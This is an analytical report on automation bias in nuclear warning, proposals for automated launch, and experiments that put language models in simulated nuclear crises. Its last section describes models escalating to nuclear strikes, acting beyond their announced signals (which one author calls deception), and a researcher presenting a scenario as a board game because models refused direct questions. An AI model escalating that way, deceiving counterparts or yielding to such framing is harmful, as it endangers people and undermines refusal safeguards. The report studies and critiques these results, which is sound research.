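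*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA from the 1990s, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the gauges contradicted them and the experimenters had said that the gauges were always accurate.

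The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent, but they still relied on it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of error but caused more of another, and students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

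Skitka's students followed about 65 percent of wrong instructions, and the cadets followed about 8 percent of wrong advice. The students were busy with other tasks and had an aid that was usually right, while the cadets had one task and had to commit to a judgment before the advice came. There is no single rate of automation bias that a risk analyst could apply to a warning center.

Expertise does not fully protect people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but researchers attributed almost half of the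 remaining mistakes to automation bias.

Reviewers disagree about what makes automation bias worse. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, list workload, complex tasks and time pressure. Lyell and Coiera found the bias even in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was hard to verify, and they note that few studies used a control group. In an experiment with prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither complex tasks nor interruptions made any difference. Difficulty of verification may be the better explanation, which is a concern in the nuclear case. A pilot can look at the gauge, but an officer who doubts a fused picture of satellite and radar data may have no such simple check.

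People can also trust machines too little. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, notes that failures reduce trust, especially the first one. It also describes people accepting a machine's output when it fits what they already believe and doubting it when it does not. A crew that expects an attack during a crisis could therefore rely too much on an alarm, yet dismiss one from the same software in a quiet year. On the Vincennes, the expectation of attack misled the crew even though the computer's data were accurate.

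### From aircraft pictures to missile warnings

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That makes them valuable, but a 22-year-old cadet answering a survey on a screen differs greatly from an experienced officer in a warning center. The officer knows from years of practice how particular sensors malfunction, which should help, but has also watched the system perform correctly for years, which may not. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that users are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. The last condition may be relevant to warning centers, since several of the Cold War alarms came in the small hours.

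Enemy aircraft were a normal part of the test, and each picture had a right answer. Warning crews have never seen a large nuclear attack, so they can't learn what a correct alarm looks like. They see many harmless launches and faults, which may make them sceptical. Scepticism probably helped in 1979 and 1980, when officers assumed quite quickly that something had gone wrong. It might help less against software that reported a plausible but false attack, and it could be dangerous if the warning were real.

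Participants had seven seconds for each picture, less than at any step in the warning chain, where officers have a few minutes and can telephone other command centers. But participants only had to look at three features, while an officer must find out whether a satellite, a radar or the software between them is at fault. Mistakes in the survey also had no consequences. Fear might make officers check more carefully or accept the machine's answer too quickly, and the West Point results don't show which is more likely.

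The survey also required everyone to form a judgement before the advice arrived. In missile warning the machine's output comes first, because a human has nothing to assess until a sensor reports something. The cadets' low error rate therefore comes from conditions more favourable than those in missile warning. The study also did not measure errors of omission, such as trusting a screen that shows nothing during a real attack.

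Over-reliance on machine advice appears among students and clinicians, in cockpit simulations and hospitals, and with both crude aids and modern AI, so it would be surprising if warning crews were immune. However, these experiments cannot establish how large the problem is among warning crews, or whether over-reliance or aversion is the bigger danger.

### What the results support

Skitka's second study is the most useful for anyone writing rules because it tested several popular remedies at once. The 144 student participants worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. The second crew member, the prompt and the order to verify each made no difference. Teaching people about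 the bias reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission.

The evidence therefore gives some support to requiring crews to train on automation bias, but training is not a cure, because even the trained students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The result for pairs should worry anyone who relies on the two-person rule, which does little when both people believe the same false information. Skitka's second crew members were also solving multiplication problems, so a colleague whose only job was to check might do better.

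Reminding officers of their responsibility looks less promising than telling them exactly how their software has failed. Goddard and colleagues list accountability among the factors that can reduce the bias, but BrainFacts reports that stressing responsibility did not help users of a hiring tool. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring, found that participants who had heard that the system made errors clicked about 22 times on one level of detailed information in the first task. Participants who were told that they were responsible clicked about 15 times, and the control group 12. The groups had only about 30 people each, and the clicks measure checking rather than good decisions.

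Experiments give reasonable support for requiring displays to show crews the evidence behind a recommendation. Goddard and colleagues favour giving information instead of recommendations, and users of the hiring tool also did better with detailed data than with a single score. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, in which showing people more of how the automation worked helped them to use it correctly, but showing its confidence level did not. Earlier experiments with graded alarms did find a benefit from showing confidence, perhaps because those participants had a second task. Because these results are mixed, it would be premature to require a confidence score on every warning. Such a score can also be wrong, as it was in 1983, when the Soviet system gave its false alarm the highest confidence level it had.

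Romeo and Conti conclude that written explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and can even strengthen misplaced trust among inexperienced users. They are more hopeful about designs that make people verify the output themselves. This supports giving crews quick access to the raw readings of a separate sensor, and counts against replacing those readings with an LLM's fluent summary.

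Two further rules follow from how people respond to reliability. First, since the cadets trusted an adviser more when they heard it was well tested, someone other than the developer should check what crews are told about their software, including any conditions in which it has not been tested. Second, in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid improved accuracy on difficult tasks, but an unreliable one was no better than having no aid, so a government could reasonably demand evidence that crews make better judgements with an AI aid than without it. This would be a performance-based rule for people and machine together, and having a human reviewer would not be enough to satisfy it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all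 accidents or errors".

### A test with warning crews

Showing this would take an experiment on serving crews. They could work in a copy of their own warning center, cut off from the live system so that simulated data could not cause a false alarm, as it did in November 1979. The experimenters would randomly assign crews to four arrangements: the existing displays, the same displays with an AI recommendation, the recommendation together with the sensor data behind it, and a version in which crews record their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The last would test whether the order of judgement and advice, which the aircraft experiment held fixed, protects people.

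Crews would have to work with the software for weeks, long enough to get used to it being right, before the experimenters planted failures. These should include false attacks with a believable number of missiles, real attacks that the software misses, and failures that corrupt two channels at once. The experimenters would vary the time available from three to fifteen minutes and record how many false attacks crews passed up the chain, how many real ones they dismissed, and whether they consulted a second sensor before deciding.

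The main obstacle is sample size. Distinguishing an error rate of 8 percent from one of 18 percent by the usual statistical standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent risk of a false positive) would take about 175 independent planted failures for each arrangement. Experimenters can't reach that number by testing the same few people repeatedly, because a crew that has caught two or three planted failures will be on its guard. They could spread the test over several years of routine training or share it among allies. Even 300 failures handled without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent.

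A smaller test could still settle some design questions. If crews who saw the sensor data caught no more false attacks than crews who saw only the recommendation, the case for requiring systems to display the data would be much weaker. The government would have good reason to keep an AI recommendation off crews' screens if it led them to report many more false attacks as real than the existing displays did, however accurate the software was by itself.

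## Whether automated nuclear threats are believed

Some strategists have argued that taking humans out of the launch decision would make nuclear threats easier to believe, because a human who guards against a machine's false alarms can also refuse to carry out a threat. If they are right, states have a reason to automate that is unrelated to accuracy.

### The commitment problem

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when both rivals have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. If one threatens to use nuclear weapons unless it gets a piece of territory, carrying out the threat would probably destroy both. Its leader would do better to back down if the other side refused, and the other side knows this. Threats made to gain something are the hardest to believe. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded from statistics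 and case studies that nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, compared nuclear rivals to two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might fall. In the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window. Governments can do something similar by putting forces on alert, staking their reputation on a public threat or letting junior officers launch, although in each case someone still has to decide to fire.

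Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system removes more of that choice than any other method. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". People would still have to build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it.

Let *q* be the probability of nuclear use that the threatened state expects if it defies the threat, *s* the probability it expects if it gives way, *D* the damage from a nuclear attack and *V* the value of what it would give up. If it weighed nothing else, it would give way when

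(*q* − *s*)*D* > *V*.

Automating the threat is meant to raise *q*, the chance of a strike if the threatened state refuses to give way. But a machine that launches by itself may also launch by mistake, which raises *s*, the chance of a strike even if the state gives way, and a state that expects to be hit whatever it does has no reason to give way.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

The closest historical example is Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues, who cite interviews with former Soviet officers, describe a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors that the leadership would activate in a crisis. If the sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff, then waited about 15 minutes to an hour for an order to halt.

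Accounts differ on what came next. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* mentions no such official. It describes special missiles that launch when contact is lost and transmit authorisation codes to the remaining nuclear forces. These may be two stages of one process, in which an officer decides and the missiles then relay the order. If so, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, though one who was cut off from the leadership and knew that nuclear weapons had already exploded.

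Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and functioning. He may be right, but a retired Russian general would have reason to say so even if it were false.

The Soviet Perimeter system is a poor precedent for automated blackmail. It was built to guarantee retaliation, and it may have made Soviet leaders less hasty, since they could wait to see whether a suspected attack was real without fearing that their deaths would prevent a response. It also required actual explosions, so a false satellite alarm like the one in 1983 could not have triggered it alone.

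### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known case for a US equivalent in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They were concerned that new weapons were cutting the time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, by one estimate they quote, and a stealthy one might arrive undetected. An enemy that thought it could strike before the president could respond might be tempted to try.

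They considered three options besides an AI system. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways, but would have to accept the deaths and damage from that strike. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could place fast weapons near its adversaries, putting them in the same danger, to try to force them into arms control. The AI system would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

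Lowther and McGiffin hedged this proposal more than its reputation suggests. They called AI "no panacea", acknowledged that it cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as it learned the board game Go, and said their main concern was shrinking decision time rather than this remedy. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. This summary is blunt, but they did write that the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming attack.

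They gave more detail about five years later. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the relevant choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before data moved forward, and any disagreement would go to a human.

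The later article compares this safeguard to the rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack. The comparison is weak because algorithms that read the same sensor all receive its faulty data, however differently engineers design them. The threat would also be less binding than it looks, since a president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but could hardly reach a command center in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched off the American coast are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. His argument is good on Avangard and Poseidon but less complete on cruise missiles, because an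 old vulnerability can still be serious.

O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the data. An adversary would flood sensors with false information before a war and attack the sensors and communication links once it began, whereas a Go program always has complete information about the board. AI has become much better at handling ambiguous material since he wrote this in 2019, but it still can't recover information that its sensors never collected. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* similarly argues that AI systems often lack the grasp of context that led Petrov to doubt his alarm.

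The most persuasive objection is that cheaper measures would do the same job. O'Brien lists mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and submarines carrying a "letter of last resort", a sealed instruction for the captain in case the government is destroyed. Such a letter also commits a leader in advance, but it gives the captain time to find out whether there has been a war. For a country with submarines always at sea, a machine that must respond within minutes adds little to deterrence and creates a new way to start a war by mistake. The objection is weaker for a state that fears losing all its retaliatory forces at once.

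### Threatening British voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes an offensive threat more effective. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and the second also says that the automated system is on.

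The researchers tested this on 800 British adults in September 2023, each of whom saw one of the two versions. In February 2024 they repeated the test with about 1,060 others, after removing the sentences that said outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024 the polling firm YouGov gave the revised wording to 117 members of parliament (MPs), who each saw both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

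| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher (p < 0.001) | Significantly higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower on a seven-point scale (p < 0.05) | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Estimated chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

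*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives the effect on public belief as "over 13" points. That figure may come from the second survey, since the summary mentions more than 1,000 citizens. The 12 or 13 points are a change in the public's estimate of a probability, while the 9 points are a change in the share of MPs willing to fight on.

The public's answers are good evidence that automation makes a threat sound more dangerous, but weaker evidence that it makes people give way. In 2023 automation raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9 to 20 percent, but in 2024 its overall effect on support was too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that in 2023 automation raised the expected risk of an accident about as much if the target gave way as if it defied the threat, so the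 gap between the two hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself push a target to back down, but that would make sense only if backing down led Russia to turn the machine off.

The MPs' responses are harder to explain. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent under human control and 39.1 percent under automation. Yet fewer of them would cross the line when the threat was automated. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

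The 9-point effect, a net change of ten or eleven people, may also be partly due to chance. On the full seven-point scale, the average MP moved by 0.18 points (p ≈ 0.04), and the 2025 version of the paper appears to use one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. If so, an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. MPs who saw both versions of the scenario could also guess what the researchers were comparing, although studies that Schwartz and Horowitz cite suggest that this rarely changes results much.

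Making the threat explicit had about twice the effect of then automating it. Before reading either version, the MPs had read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Moving from that warning to an explicit threat under human control shifted their responses by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. A government that wanted to frighten parliament could therefore get most of the effect from an explicit threat without automating it.

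Besides changing who decides, the automated threat included a second public announcement by Putin and could be triggered merely by deploying strike aircraft, so some of the effect may come from these details. The surveys also covered only one crisis and one threatened country, and asked for opinions that had no consequences for the respondents. In a real crisis, ministers would have advisers, allies and days to debate, and they could look for ways to blind or disable the system. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest" and note that large shares of both groups did not change their views.

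### The incentive to bluff

If automated threats frighten adversaries, a government might gain that advantage by announcing a launch system it hasn't built, without risking an accidental launch. An adversary that understands this will discount even true announcements. It may also suspect that a real system has a hidden override, because leaders are usually reluctant to give up control of such decisions. Publishing the source code might settle the matter, but it would also show the adversary where to attack.

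An automated nuclear threat could still influence a target that only partly believes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a target expects nuclear use with 90 percent probability if the machine is real and 30 percent if a human decides. If the target sees a one in ten chance that the machine is real, its overall estimate rises from 30 to 36 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz say their results suggest that a reasonable non-zero probability could be enough to make a state consider backing down. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but their surveys can't confirm it, because they told every respondent that intelligence agencies had verified the system and never varied how certain this was.

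The MPs seem to have been sceptical anyway. If they had fully accepted that a working machine would launch automatically, their estimate should have been far above 39 percent. Perhaps they expected a malfunction or an override, or didn't believe the story. Real governments would probably be at least as doubtful without such confirmation. A demonstration of the system or an intercepted order might persuade them. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust his own army.

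### What this means for a ban

A ban on automated launch might require states to give up a coercive advantage, although its advocates often argue as if states would lose nothing. If automation brought only danger, a treaty would mostly record what each state would do on its own. But if automation also offers an advantage, a state may want its rivals to keep humans in control while it keeps the option of removing them. Russia is the obvious concern because, unlike Britain, China, France and the United States, it has made no public commitment to human control.

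The experiment is enough to reject the assumption that restraint suits everyone, but it does not show that automation would benefit a state overall. Any advantage also depends on the other side not automating. If both sides automate, neither can frighten the other into backing down, and both risk a malfunction. Rivals therefore share a reason to accept a ban, though each would still be tempted to break it in a crisis it was losing.

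Schwartz and Horowitz propose a legally binding agreement that signatories would also write into domestic law, along with sanctions announced in advance against states that build automated nuclear launch systems. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. Verification is easier when a state uses such a system for coercion, because it has to communicate the threat for it to work. A ban on threatening automated launch, as well as on building the system, would also cover bluffs, and other states could identify a prohibited threat without inspecting any software. The ban would do nothing about a secret system built only for retaliation.

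## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested LLMs in simulated nuclear crises by giving them the role of a leader or adviser and recording what they choose. In some experiments the models use nuclear weapons in almost every game, while in others they almost never do, and GPT-5.2 has produced both results.

### The experiments of 2024

Two studies from 2024 shaped this line of work. In one, Rivera and colleagues had a single LLM play all eight nations in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), who rebuilt the game for *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, explain that each action had a score, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

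"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" reports that all five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. The models rarely used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. A government would be unlikely to buy a model without this training.

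Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that offered no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Later papers sometimes omit the "could" and say that the models were more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues' study is valuable mainly for its comparison with people, which hardly anyone has repeated.

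The models Rivera tested were all released in 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The study's design is still relevant, as is the concern that an LLM's advice might lead a government into war.

### Twenty-one games between three models

*AI Arms and Influence*, by a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes the experiment that drew most of the attention in 2026 (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

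The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads, better technology and a cautious president. Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a premier described in the briefing as unpredictable and dramatic. Each of the seven scenarios gives the states a reason for conflict, such as a race for mineral deposits or the fear of a first strike.

Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's move, announces a signal and chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move at once, picking from a ladder of 30 options that runs from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models see descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne assigns them, such as −95 for surrender, 0 for returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack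 on the enemy's capital and population. Actions scored 125 or higher, where nuclear signalling begins, have a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs. Only the side whose action escalated learns that it was an accident.

Territory determines the winner. The side that chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ends the game. A threat to destroy cities gains little extra territory until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, after which it counts in full. These rules reward escalation, especially the first nuclear strike. The models never saw the underlying numbers, but they saw the territory shift. Nuclear combat also weakens both armies, but neither side loses territory because of civilian deaths.

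Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the announced signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
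| Games won | 67% | 33% | 50% |

In the first row, Claude reached the tactical level in 12 of its appearances and GPT-5.2 in nine. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the row is not a sound basis for ranking the models.

The difference between GPT-5.2's open-ended games and its games with a deadline is much better supported. It reached the tactical level in one of six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. If the games were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. GPT-5.2 also lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

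Payne interprets this as time pressure overcoming a restraint that RLHF had instilled, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that the restraint came from RLHF. The effect of time pressure is also uncertain, because the deadline games used different scenarios. The first-strike scenario includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Another refers to the regime's possible destruction and adds that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the text. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the situation, but weaker evidence that the deadlines were the reason it changed.

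Three appearances ended in all-out nuclear war, but only one was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule raised both choices to the top of the ladder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's chart presents these accidents as GPT-5.2's behaviour. That criticism of the chart is fair, although Payne explains the accidents in the surrounding text. Accidents may also have raised the tactical figures, since they happened in 86 percent of games.

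In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options below zero, which run from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make it less puzzling, because a concession loses territory whenever the opponent picks anything higher. The scenarios also include warnings that backing down will make allies defect or rivals attack. The models did choose "Return to Start Line" 45 times. This option withdraws every unit to where it stood before the crisis, which a government might well call backing down, but Payne does not count it as a concession.

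Payne also found that threats rarely worked. After an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. This figure measures how often threats made an opponent back down during a conflict, so it is weak evidence about deterrence, which succeeds when the opponent never starts one. For tactical nuclear use, Payne gives the de-escalation rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another, which could be a difference of one case in 28. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

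His claim that the models deceive each other has a similar problem. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels, but in most of its mid-level and high-level moves it did more than it had announced. Payne calls this cunning. But according to an appendix to his paper, a model sees its opponent's signal only on the following turn, when the action is already known. If so, a false signal could not mislead the opponent about the accompanying move, though it could damage the sender's reputation.

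### Where the 95 percent comes from

Payne uses his best-known figure, 95 percent (20 of 21 games), for two different findings. He writes in one passage that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games, and in another that 95 percent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". Both findings can be true. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over alliances, and the game ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

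King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), reports nuclear signalling in its headline and the use of tactical nuclear weapons in a quotation from Payne. Most of the press reported the tactical use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly gives the figure as 20 of 21 matches. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) has the same figure but adds that all the models used tactical weapons in nearly all simulations, which is not true of GPT-5.2. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* misstates the share of games as a share of decisions.

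An average game contained about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95 percent of games would include at least one strike. The choices in a real game are not independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly uncommon decision can occur in nearly every game.

Even the correct figure, 20 of 21 games, may be slightly too high. Payne counts every rung from 450 upwards as tactical use, including two, at 850 and 950, that his ladder describes as threats against cities. Claude's output justified one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before anyone had fired a weapon. If no strike followed in any of those games, nuclear weapons were detonated in only 17 of the 21.

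### One recommendation at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, asked language models for single recommendations instead of having them play games. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, contains 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 cover three decisions, with 25 scenarios each: whether to join an arms-control agreement, how hard to press another state to give up a nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country made the decision and sometimes added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

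An escalation prompt offers five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those answers recommended a threat, not use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, although it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

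A model's behaviour in a crisis did not predict its other advice. GLM and Gemini both rejected arms control about 70 percent of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful in the escalation scenarios. At least 99 percent of each model's answers opposed building nuclear weapons, whichever country was asking, including South Africa, which once built them. This near-unanimity may reflect the models' training more than an analysis of the country's situation.

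Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. Five identical answers is a strict test, since even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would pass on only about 44 percent of prompts. More seriously, on 24 percent of prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have replaced a nuclear threat with a milder option, or the reverse.

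Part of this variation comes from the settings. Jensen and colleagues reshuffled the options for every run and set the temperature to 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, so a lower setting would have made the answers more uniform, but it would also have hidden how close the decision was.

The models' answers varied greatly depending on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser should take that into account. An earlier study by Jensen and others, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That study covered foreign policy more broadly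 and used older models, so both results may be right, but neither reliably predicts how the next model will treat a given country.

The added sentences, which told a model that its state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, had a smaller effect. They raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

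The five fixed options leave out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as private talks or a request for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers. They also chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time to propose conditional cooperation. The high rates of refusing arms control therefore partly reflect the lack of an option to bargain.

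### Why the results differ so much

Payne's models reached the tactical level in most of their games, while those of Jensen and colleagues recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers. One reason is that a game offers more chances for nuclear use than a single answer does. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, a series of 31 choices would include at least one use about 45 percent of the time. This would explain perhaps half of the difference.

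The rest probably comes from the models' goals. Payne's models played to win against an opponent that kept escalating, under rules that rewarded escalation. Their stated reasons often repeat the instructions. In one game, Claude's stated grounds for a strategic threat were its "role as aggressor" and the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne replies to this kind of criticism that the three models behaved very differently when given the same text, so the text can't have dictated the outcome. That shows that the models differ, but a prompt can make all of them escalate more without making them behave alike.

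An informal test supports this explanation. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the players at first set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the organisers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

Touchent (2026) went furthest in making a launch attractive. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, an LLM advises a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with an unarmed rival over a fictional resource. A launch destroys the rival and wins the game, and the rival cannot retaliate. Touchent tells the model that its leadership expects it to win, and he does not mention civilians. He presented the scenario as an academic board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked about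 nuclear use directly. Refusing is arguably the best thing an adviser could do here, so his launch rates partly measure how well the game framing prevents refusals.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Outdo an armed opponent over up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
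| Payne, games with a deadline | Outdo an armed opponent within 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against an unarmed rival | 100% of runs |

The four rows can't be compared exactly, because they use different units and Payne's counts include the rungs that are only threats. But the same model still went from almost never to always. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were tested in two of the studies, varied about as much. The percentage of the time that an LLM uses nuclear weapons therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the set-up.

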